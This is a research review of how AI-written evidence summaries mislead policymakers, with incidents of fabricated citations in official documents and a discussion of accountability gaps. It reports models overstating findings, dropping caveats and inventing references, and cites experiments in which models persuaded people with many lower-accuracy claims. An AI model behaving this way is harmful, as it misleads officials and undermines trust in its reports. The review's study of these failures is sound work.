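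Phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed their agreement or trust. An organisation that asked its staff only whether they trusted a summary could therefore miss this effect. The 39% figure covers both sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

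Asking another model to check the text may not solve the problem. When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task, the models caught contradictions and invented claims with high accuracy but were much less reliable at spotting omissions.

### How widely readers apply a finding

Readers can also take a claim more broadly than its writer meant. For *Generics in science communication*, Peters and colleagues gave the same survey to 192 people without postgraduate degrees, 240 people with them, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The survey presented 18 findings from psychology and medicine, each as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each finding applied and how credible it was.

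Across all groups, generics scored 0.36 points higher for breadth than past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than hedged ones. But past-tense versions scored slightly higher than generics for credibility, by 0.05 points. A writer who keeps "reduced" instead of changing it to "reduces" can therefore narrow the claim without losing credibility. Hedging lowered credibility by 0.14 points, which is a small drop on a five-point scale.

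Psychologists rated generics as 0.32 points less broad than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them as 0.48 points less broad. ChatGPT-5 rated them as 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek as 0.53 points broader. A specialist might therefore write a generic with a narrow meaning in mind, and a policymaker might read it broadly. Experts who worked outside the sciences or did not state their field did not differ significantly from laypeople. That group was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a well-educated official will read a medical claim as a medical researcher would.

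The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version in 52% of its responses, often on the grounds that direct wording is easier for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants and chose the "suggests" version 56% of the time.

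People preferred a hedge even though hedged findings had scored lower for credibility. This mismatch may have arisen because the ratings combined "suggests" with "might". Many participants disliked "might", and one wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". An adviser who wants to keep a caveat may therefore do better to name the study and say what it suggests than to add "might" to every sentence.

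### Whether readers recognise AI writing

Readers might be more careful if they knew a model had written the text, but they often can't tell. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, 69 people with machine-learning expertise evaluated research abstracts. People had written some, Llama 3.1 8B had written others from the full papers, and the same model had edited the rest. About half the participants had to guess which kind they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, close to the one in three expected by chance. Of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts, they identified three and thought people had written 20 without AI help.

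The other participants knew how each abstract had been written. On a scale from −2 to +2, their trust averaged 0.83 for AI-edited abstracts, 0.78 for human ones and 0.54 for fully AI-written ones. Participants who had to guess averaged 0.28, 0.38 and 0.51 for the same three types, none significantly different from neutral. Average trust was higher with disclosure, even for the fully AI-written abstracts. Most of the earlier experiments that Akpinar and colleagues review found the opposite, and their own study had too few participants to settle the question.

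When people saw all three versions of an abstract and knew where each came from, they most often chose the AI-edited one. The researchers did not ask them to check the abstracts against the papers, so their choices reflected how the text read.

### Checking outside the laboratory

Some readers do question what chatbots tell them. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, which run up to 2025. In 368,644 of these, the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

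Asking "Are you sure?" is a weak check because the question goes back to the same system that gave the answer, especially since models in He's policy test tended to repeat their mistakes. The records also don't show whether people clicked on a source or searched elsewhere, so someone who checked an answer carefully could still count as having accepted it. The analysis leaves out people who copied an answer into a document and never replied, although they may be the most relevant group for policy briefings.

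Checking was also uneven. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth were those in which users raised questions or objections in at least 71% of those exchanges. Heavily questioned conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a technical problem and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. An official who asks a chatbot to draft a briefing is also seeking information, but may treat the result as writing to polish.

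When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were only about 10% more likely to ask for support rather than accept it, after adjustment for the topic, the model and other factors. This is a correlation, but it suggests that adding "may" to a summary won't by itself prompt many readers to check it.

The answers often sounded better sourced than they were, since a phrase such as "research shows" gives readers no link to check. Biswas and Lin detected references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. Their detector made mistakes, and a small manual check suggests that the true figure for references to authorities is about 21%. The saved records may also have lost some links that users saw, but the gap is still large.

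An AI model labelled the users' replies, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it marked as checks or challenges. The reviewer did not look for checks or challenges the model had missed, so the true rate of questioning is uncertain.

### Persuasion through the number of claims

Experiments on political persuasion provide more evidence that detail influences readers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to change people's minds using different assigned strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values.

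An instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. An AI model rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in the whole project, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

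When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, more of its claims were false but it did not become more persuasive. This suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. More likely, the models persuaded people by making many claims, and became less accurate as they made more.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) adds evidence that quantity matters. AI was more persuasive than human experts, but it lost this advantage when researchers limited how much it could produce. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. A human adviser might therefore gain the same advantage by filling a briefing with facts, but would take much longer than an AI.

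Summarising research differs from political persuasion. The models in these experiments argued for one side and could answer each objection as it came up. A model summarising ten papers should not argue for a side, and the papers limit which claims it can properly make. The loss of accuracy may therefore be much smaller in a summary, and these experiments can't show whether it occurs there at all.

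Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, a difference of 2.9 points. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. A written summary could therefore influence its reader considerably, but a follow-up conversation with the chatbot might influence them more.

### Officials and conservation managers

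Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who take online surveys, and the specialists worked mainly in psychology, medicine or machine learning. None of the experiments set out to recruit officials, policy advisers or conservation managers. Researchers have tested AI assistance with caseworkers at nonprofit organisations and with examiners who establish the facts of individual cases, but neither task involves weighing a body of research.

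Officials could do better or worse than the people in these studies. A reserve manager who has spent years fencing ponds would probably notice an implausible claim about newts. In Wu's experiment, people with firmer initial beliefs moved less towards the AI's position. But firm beliefs also make mistaken views harder to correct, and a minister's adviser often has to cover an unfamiliar subject in an afternoon. According to research on automation bias, people under that kind of pressure are especially likely to skip checks.

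A planned trial in Sri Lanka, registered as *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, will study people closer to the real setting. It will test an AI tool meant to bring research into economic policymaking, and is due to end in January 2028. The researchers plan to measure attitudes to evidence and AI, how people use evidence in their work, and how much they use the tool. These measures could show whether policymakers adopt the tool, but not whether they notice its errors.

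## Documented errors in official reports and policy submissions

Experiments can measure errors and readers' reactions, but only real incidents can show what happens when false evidence reaches an official decision. Few such incidents are publicly documented, and most involve references to studies or reports that don't exist. In some cases, nobody has established that a language model produced the false references.

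### Teen pregnancy grants in the United States

On 23 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had provided $101 million for the year. By law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest pays for developing and testing new ones. The notices required all grant holders to teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant understanding how a healthy body works.

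The notices cited seven articles in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the local governments and charities that sued HHS, could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real articles didn't support the claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, but HHS cited it for a claim about how adolescents make sexual decisions. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, but HHS cited it to show that girls taught body literacy are more likely to stay abstinent.

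The wrong journal names gave Talmor a reason to track down the real articles. If the names had been right, a checker might have confirmed that the articles existed and stopped there.

In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the faulty references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." He inferred AI use from the pattern of errors and did not find that anyone at the department had used a model. The ruling is also preliminary. The government barely contested the evidence and argued that emergency proceedings did not allow a full discussion.

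On 19 August, Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy while the case continues. Cooper would probably have granted the injunction even if all seven articles had been real, because the citations take up only one passage of his 61-page opinion and he had several other grounds. HHS had banned content that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors without defining the term. Uncontested evidence indicated that programmes teaching only abstinence generally fail to delay sex or reduce pregnancy. HHS had also changed its policy without acknowledging or explaining the change.

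The citations probably didn't persuade HHS to adopt the policy. The department had already issued many of the same restrictions in July 2025, and another judge struck them down that October. The requirement to teach body literacy was new, and the ruling doesn't explain how officials chose it. But one of the notices acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching the subject, so officials knew they had little to build on. They may well have decided on the policy first and added the references later.

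Grant holders suffered the largest losses. HHS had already terminated dozens of grants, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams, and Cooper declined to restore them because a different court might have jurisdiction. It is unclear whether the false citations caused these losses. HHS said it ended Hennepin County's grant because the county's curriculum encouraged sexual activity, and King County's partly because the programme failed to list the risks of birth control.

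The ruling also suggests that an agency can't easily repair faulty evidence after publication. US courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it made the decision. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy, but Cooper disregarded this because the notices said otherwise. Likewise, HHS probably couldn't defend these notices by finding better studies now, although it could issue new notices.

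### South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew its Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy 17 days after publishing it, because the document cited fake research. According to *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* by Bhattacharya (2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, the country had been about to become the first in Africa to adopt a policy creating a formal ethics board to oversee AI.

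Solly Malatsi, the minister of communications and digital technologies, said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations were included "without proper verification". His statement about a government document is stronger evidence of AI use than a judge's remark about the other side's footnotes, but it is still an inference, not an account from the person who inserted the references. Malatsi promised "consequence management", a South African term for disciplinary measures, for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

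In this case, the discovery of the error clearly changed what the government did, but the withdrawal doesn't show whether the fake research had shaped any of the proposals. The drafters could have wanted an ethics board for reasons unrelated to the studies they cited.

The damage was limited because the document was a draft that outsiders could read before it took effect. An official's briefing note to a minister usually has no public draft stage.

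### A wind farm in Queensland

Rainforest Reserves Australia is a conservation charity that began by planting trees and now campaigns against renewable energy projects. It opposed Moonlight Range, a planned wind farm of up to 450 megawatts near Rockhampton in Queensland, expected to cost A$1 billion. The state government approved the project in December 2024 but then reopened the decision. The group used its web page *Moonlight Range wind complex* (Rainforest Reserves Australia, 2025) to urge people to send in their views by 14 March 2025, and also sent its own submission.

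In May, Jarrod Bleijie, the deputy premier and planning minister, overturned the approval. The developer has since sought federal approval, according to RenewEconomy's *Billion-dollar wind and battery project axed by Queensland LNP forges ahead*.

The errors came up at an Australian Senate hearing in November 2025. RenewEconomy's *‘Sloppy’, ‘misleading’, and funded by whom?* is the fullest account. It is a commentary openly hostile to the group, but it quotes the exchanges at length. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator, said seven of the submission's 15 references were "completely false". One was a 2018 report by an environmental protection agency on contamination at the Oakey wind farm. She said Queensland had no such agency and there was no Oakey wind farm.

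The group's vice-president, Steven Nowakowski, replied, "I didn't write it", and called the matter a distraction. The group later conceded that "minor factual corrections may be necessary", but maintained that its broader claims about environmental damage were accurate.

The group also sent a submission to the Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate and energy, including the role of generative AI. According to the Australian National University's *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, this submission also described nonexistent wind farms and cited nonexistent academic articles. The inquiry's official list, the Australian Senate's *Appendix 1* (2026), still includes it as submission 14. Beside it are replies to adverse comments from Robert Brulle and the Australian Conservation Foundation, though the list doesn't describe the comments.

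The evidence of AI use is stronger than in the US case, but accounts differ on what the AI did. The climate news outlet Drilled reports that the group's Senate submission was written using AI. Sunshine Coast Birds (2026), a blog sympathetic to the group, says that the group admitted using AI to edit submissions and that this led to the errors. If the blog is right, people may have written the arguments themselves, and a model asked only to edit the wording may have introduced false sources.

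The public evidence doesn't establish Ananda-Rajah's claim to the group that its submission had "led to the cancellation of a wind farm". Bleijie said a review had found that the application did not meet requirements, and Nowakowski said the local community had opposed the project independently. The group also ran an online portal for lodging objections, so any influence it had may have come more from the number of objections than from its references. When the senator asked how many of the objectors lived near the site, Nowakowski said he had "no idea". The group announced "WE WON!" on its web page, but campaigners often claim credit for decisions that officials made for other reasons.

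Ananda-Rajah also asked whether the state government had contacted the group about the questionable information before cancelling the project. "Not to my knowledge", Nowakowski replied. If he was right, officials may have relied on the submission without checking it, or given it so little weight that they saw no need to check. Finding out which would require the department's own assessment of the submissions.

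Wind farms can harm wildlife, so a planning department needs good evidence on where the risk is greatest. A submission with invented sources makes it easier for officials and developers to dismiss genuine concerns about the same site.

### Other reports and submissions

A report by the consulting firm Deloitte for a Canadian provincial government had a similar fault. The report, which was meant to help address a shortage of nurses and doctors, cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Even a careful reader may trust a fake finding because it carries a respected name. The false citations also harm the researchers, who appear to have reached conclusions that they never published. The use of AI is alleged, and it is unclear whether the fake studies affected any decision on staffing.

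The White House's "MAHA Report", an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., drew the same criticism in 2025. HealthDay says *The Washington Post* found that some of the report's references appeared to be AI-generated. The assessment covered so much that it would be hard to trace the effect of one false reference on any particular policy.

An Australian parliamentary committee published a submission on an official website that contained false, AI-generated information about a third party. The submission later had to be withdrawn. In iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*, Senator Richard Colbeck asks whether committee staff have the capacity to check what they receive.

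Checking the references in submissions would take a lot of time. The Senate inquiry into climate misinformation published 243 submissions, according to the introduction to its report, *Chapter 1* (Australian Senate, 2026). If each had 15 references, like the Moonlight Range submission, and staff spent five minutes looking up each one, the work would take about 300 hours, or nearly eight weeks full-time for one person. This would show which sources existed, but not whether they supported the claims.

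### Environmental assessment and land management

Few documented cases come from the areas where conservation managers work. The Queensland case concerned land use, but the false references came from a campaign group, not the government's own assessment. None of the other cases involved species protection or reserve management.

This could change as agencies start to use AI for environmental assessments. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must take a "hard look" at the environmental consequences of major federal actions. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, reports that some agencies are piloting AI to help prepare the required environmental impact statements. Saren questions whether such statements would survive in court and whether the public could still take part meaningfully. The ruling on teen pregnancy grants suggests how a court might respond, because challenges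 to impact statements usually come under the same law on administrative procedure. A court that found invented studies in an impact statement would have reason to doubt that the agency had taken a hard look, but might still uphold the decision if the rest of the analysis was sound.

The blog Southern Fried Science raises the possibility that an environmental impact assessment could cite nonexistent studies or a fisheries plan could rely on invented population data, but it reports no actual cases. The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because many management decisions leave little for outsiders to check. For example, if a warden asks a chatbot whether to fence a pond and then fences it, there may be no published document or reference list.

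### What a fake citation proves about AI use

A reference to a nonexistent source proves that somebody failed to check it, but not that a model invented it. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal in which a lawyer's brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain how they got there, but said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the false cases came from, but it removed the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

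The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 supposedly documented AI incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the ruling did not support this classification, but adds that the lawyer's denial is not independent proof that AI played no part.

A writer can also introduce a false reference by misremembering a title or naming the wrong journal, which could in principle explain three of the five faulty references in the HHS notices. Other writers copy references from papers without opening the sources. One in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited at least one nonexistent study, so an official who has never used a model could still repeat a reference that one invented.

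Two completely invented articles in a list of seven are harder to explain this way, so Cooper's suspicion was reasonable. A chat log, a draft's editing history or an admission would be better evidence, and would also help to show whether a model wrote the argument, found the sources or only tidied the text. The references alone can't show this, because an official may have decided on a policy, written the case for it and only then asked a chatbot for citations. These incidents are therefore weaker evidence about AI syntheses than they first appear.

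Counts of AI incidents may include false references that people produced, and they miss AI-written documents whose references are all real.

### Why invented references dominate the record

Anyone with an internet connection can show that a cited study doesn't exist, and the result is hard to dispute. It is harder to show that a summary overstates a real study, because a checker has to obtain the paper, understand it and compare the wording. The writer can then reply that the summary was a fair interpretation. Omitted studies are harder still to catch, because they leave no reference to look up.

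Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a set of official reports contains 10 fabricated citations and 150 unsupported ones, roughly the ratio implied by the lower estimate from Jeong's test of AI agents. If checkers catch 80% of the fabricated citations but only 2% of the unsupported ones, they will report eight fabricated citations and three unsupported ones. The public would conclude that fabrication was the main problem, although unsupported citations were 15 times as common.

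Documents full of errors are also overrepresented in the record, because their errors are easier to find. Five of the seven articles in the HHS notices were challenged, so anyone who looked up three of them would have found at least one fault. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that most of the scientific papers found to contain fabricated citations had only one or two among several dozen references. If a report has 40 references and one is fake, a reader who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

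Many more cases have come from the courts than from government reports. According to the same *Fortune* article, when a project began tracking court decisions about AI-generated errors, such cases appeared two or three times a month, and a year later there were about five a day. Much of the increase may reflect growing use of AI, but judges and lawyers have also become more alert to the problem. Courts are unusually good at finding false citations because each side has a reason to check the other's sources and a judge may check both. The number of cases still does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly.

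Policy documents get this kind of attention only when somebody has a strong reason to examine them. Talmor was challenging the HHS policy in court. Ananda-Rajah, in an inquiry into misinformation, was questioning a group that had campaigned against a wind farm. Both had a document with a short list of references. An internal briefing that supports a popular or obscure decision may never have such a reader, and may not list its sources at all.

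This also makes it hard to judge how much AI errors have harmed decisions. References often appear in the document that justifies a choice, which is sometimes written after officials have decided, so false references may have little effect on the outcome. An overstated or one-sided summary is more likely to cause harm earlier, while an adviser is still comparing options. If an AI synthesis led a manager to reject a promising option, the final report might not mention it.

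## Why responsibility for errors is hard to assign

When a senator questioned the group behind the Queensland wind farm submission about its false references, the group's vice-president said he hadn't written the submission. Almost anyone who handles an AI-written evidence summary can give a similar answer.

In a hypothetical case, a council has to decide whether a builder may drain a pond that newts use if the builder digs a new one elsewhere. A study reports that newts "may colonise replacement ponds within five years if other newt ponds lie nearby". The council's consultant uses an AI tool, which shortens this to "newts colonise replacement ponds within five years". The sentence ends up in a briefing, and the council approves the scheme. There are no other newt ponds nearby, and ten years later the new pond has no newts.

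### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes a forum an explanation, the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a parliament or court. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't enforce a recommendation, but parliament can press the minister to act on it.

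A language model can't be held accountable for what it writes. It can generate a reason for dropping "may" from a finding, but nobody can oblige it to attend a hearing and it has no job or reputation to lose, so someone else has to answer for the wording.

Bovens also separates accountability from transparency. If the council publishes its prompts and the tool's search log, critics can use them, but nobody has to read or judge them. The council becomes accountable when, for example, a committee can call in the head of planning, ask why the briefing left out the condition and act on the answer. Public consultation isn't accountability either, because it comes before the decision. Comments on a draft might catch the error, but they don't oblige anyone to explain it.

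Public bodies usually answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes". Councillors might ask whether the scheme was worth the loss of the pond. A court would ask whether the decision was lawful, and an auditor would ask whether the council followed a sound procedure. A professional body could examine whether the consultant's work met its standards, and a local wildlife group would ask what happened to the newts. The professional body could consider the missing caveat a serious lapse, but it could hardly matter to the court.

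### Six defences for one sentence

At least six people or companies had some influence over the sentence about newts. The table sets out what each one controlled and could have seen, and the defence each might offer:

| Actor | What they controlled | What they could have seen | Their defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and testing | How often the model strengthens claims in tests | "We can't foresee every use of a general model" |
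| Tool vendor | The search, the prompt and the screen layout | Test results for the whole tool | "We link each sentence to its source and tell users to check" |
| Consultant | The choice of tool and the text of the report | The AI synthesis and the study | "The study is real and on the right subject" |
| Council analyst | The wording of the briefing | The consultant's report and, with some effort, the study | "We paid an expert and I relied on the report" |
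| Reviewer | Whether the briefing went forward | The briefing and the report | "I compared the two and they matched" |
| Head of planning | The decision, the deadline and staff time | The briefing | "I followed the advice" |

None of these defences is absurd, but each depends on somebody else having checked. The vendor relied on the consultant to open the study, and the analyst, reviewer and head of planning assumed the consultant had done so. The consultant was in the best position to notice the missing words. The head of planning had the most power over how carefully anyone checked, but saw the least evidence.

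### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of assigning responsibility for errors predates language models. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that people usually respond badly, by blaming either the person at the top or the whole group. He preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

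Normally, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. But suppose the council analyst cuts every sentence to eight words and would have removed the caveat even if the AI tool had kept it. The consultant could then say that the error made no difference. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects this excuse because, if "someone else would have done it" clears one person, it clears each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause, so the consultant's error is still a cause.

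Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. No one person in the chain caused the loss of the newts, but it is fairly easy to identify who could have compared the sentence with the study and did not.

The second test deals with ignorance and pressure. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. According to Thompson, officials who did not foresee a particular mistake are still not excused if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Belem and colleagues found that models often strengthen cautious claims. As such findings become widely known among consultants, it will be harder for them to claim that they could not have foreseen a dropped "may".

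Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. An analyst given one afternoon to write a briefing, for example, could deliver it unchecked or late. The deadline reduces the analyst's blame but doesn't remove it, because the analyst could have written "not checked against the study" at the top. The person who set the deadline is also partly responsible.

Thompson accepts that the harm can still be out of proportion to everyone's faults. In the council's case, a few small lapses led to the loss of a population of newts. He therefore also asks who designed the process, or knew it was faulty and had the power to change it. For the future, he would give named people the job of watching for such faults. They would need to be independent enough to criticise the organisation and have enough inside knowledge to understand it. These requirements conflict, because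 the best inside knowledge often comes from friends and colleagues. He concedes that this solution to the problem of many hands adds more people, though with clearer duties.

Looking only at the process leaves individuals' decisions unexamined. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided assigning individual blame, and Thompson reports that one of its chairs later said a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". An inquiry into the newt pond that blamed "an AI error" would be similarly comfortable for everyone involved, because nobody would have to ask why the consultant didn't open the study or why the head of planning allowed one afternoon for the briefing.

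### Holding organisations or individuals to account

A forum that faces many hands can choose whom to call. Bovens describes four options:

- the organisation as a whole
- the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private
- any member, on the principle that all are answerable for the group
- each individual, in proportion to his or her own contribution.

He considers the last of these the fairest. He argues that holding any one member answerable for the whole group is rarely fair, because it ignores the difference between the director who ordered something and the clerk who processed the data. This approach may suit small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet.

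Courts often judge the organisation as a whole, so they don't have to work out which official did what. In the dispute over teen pregnancy grants, the judge blocked the policy without establishing who had inserted the false references. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards. But a court could decide whether the council's approval was lawful without deciding who should have caught the missing caveat.

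All four options work best inside one organisation, but the newt sentence passed through four organisations. The head of planning can discipline the analyst but has no authority over an engineer at the tool vendor. If the council hired only the consultant, it may have no direct dealings with the vendor or the model developer.

Ammar and colleagues, who warned that AI syntheses could "diffuse accountability", include a diagram of shared responsibility in their roadmap for applied ecology. It divides tasks among researchers, conservation organisations, government agencies, funders, journals and policymakers. For example, researchers validate and document systems, while agencies handle compliance and audits. The diagram is useful for planning, but it does not show whom each group would answer to or what would happen if it failed. It also groups the developers of models and tools with researchers,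 although a company selling a summarising tool to councils has different incentives from a university ecologist.

### Machines that nobody controls

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines make the problem worse. A responsibility gap occurs when no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame for a harm. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

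The operating instructions for an ordinary machine describe what it will do. The user takes control from the manufacturer and accepts responsibility with it. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody could have expected that from the instructions.

Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to traffic, and one leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The missed meeting costs a lot of money. Neither the manufacturer nor the people running the building could have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thought that blaming any of them would be unjust, so society must either stop using such machines, which he considered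 unrealistic, or deal with the gap in responsibility.

The argument fits a written summary much less well. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't keep changing as the lifts do, although a vendor may replace one model with another. More importantly, a summary has no effect until someone acts on it. The sentence about newts was in a report, where anyone could compare it with the study. The consultant could control what went into the report even without being able to predict what the model would write.

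Part of the argument does apply here. A neural network contains no list of facts or rules that its developers could read, so they have to test it to learn how it behaves. Tests can show how often a model omits caveats but not which ones it will omit next. Matthias thought such statistics were no use in assigning responsibility, because good average performance does not rule out a particular error.

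Under Thompson's rule on negligence, by contrast, knowing that a kind of mistake is probable creates a duty to guard against it. This rule seems better for evidence summaries. The council only needed somebody to read one study before it approved the loss of a pond, which didn't require predicting the missing caveat.

Checking a summary is harder when there are more studies. Matthias considered having a human expert confirm every diagnosis by a machine that detects lung cancer. He rejected the idea because people would use the machine where no expert was available, and wrote that nobody would need the machine if every one could have a supervising expert.

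A council that buys an AI synthesis of 200 papers has a similar problem, because reading them all would use up most of the time the tool saved. Someone who read just the three papers that matter most to the decision would need far less time and would probably catch a dropped caveat.

### Four separate gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who talk about "the" responsibility gap are combining at least four problems. They also point out that learning machines are not the only cause, since large bureaucracies can produce such gaps without any AI. The last column applies their categories to the newt pond:

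| Gap | What is missing | At the newt pond |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for the harm | Each lapse was small and everyone has a partial excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The analyst can't say why the caveat disappeared |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to a forum | The council can't explain how the tool selected and condensed studies |
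| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in advance | The vendor's engineers think that checking is the user's job |

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. It is probably small for a dropped caveat, because the consultant had both the sentence and the study.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the moral accountability gap with a doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis and can't explain the result to a patient. An analyst with an AI-written summary is in a better position, because they can check a claim, such as that newts colonise new ponds, without knowing why the model wrote it. They can read the study and correct the claim if the study doesn't support it. But if a councillor asks why the tool used that study and not another, the analyst has the same problem as the doctor. The analyst can't learn that from any single paper, and may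 have no other way to find out.

The public accountability gap fits evidence summaries best. Drawing on research into public administration, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems moved discretion from the officials who dealt with individual citizens to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies. Those companies don't answer to voters and may refuse to explain how their systems work. They cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

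A summarising tool moves discretion in a similar way. Someone at the vendor chose how many passages the search would pass to the model, and perhaps wrote a standing instruction to use "clear, direct language". That instruction could lead the model to drop caveats from thousands of briefings. The person who wrote it may not have thought of it as a decision about evidence, and councillors are unlikely to ask about it.

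This can also be a gap in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a technology manager who sincerely believes that a product benefits the public and that limiting its harmful effects is somebody else's job. Other people recognise their duty but lack the training to fulfil it, or can't resist pressure from above. An engineer at the vendor might know that the tool drops caveats but fail to persuade the company to delay its release.

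Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a new technical or legal tool to solve all four problems by itself. Even if the vendor's software could show exactly why "may" disappeared, someone would still have to read the explanation and have a reason to act on it.

They also discuss Ryan Calo's argument that US law's usual assumptions about what a defendant intended, knew or could foresee may not hold for AI systems that behave unpredictably. The traditional assumption that a maker has exclusive control is also hard to apply when manufacturers, programmers and users all influence the result. For evidence summaries, control looks harder to establish than foresight. Many people could foresee that a model will sometimes drop a caveat, but several of them helped produce the sentence that reached the council.

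### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Someone can still take the blame when there is a gap in responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the blame fell on people who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

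Elish builds on four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 1996:

- the problem of many hands
- the habit of treating bugs as inevitable
- the temptation to blame the computer
- companies' ownership of software without liability for it.

All four barriers apply easily to written summaries, because they concern people's attitudes and business practices and don't depend on autonomous machines. The word "hallucination", for example, can make an error sound like something that just happens to software, much as "bug" does. Elish argues that when such barriers leave a gap in responsibility, the operator may end up taking the blame.

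One case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another instrument, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe involved in the accident and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

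Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly after monitoring for a long time, but the rules don't cover that difficulty. If the autopilot meets its specification, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

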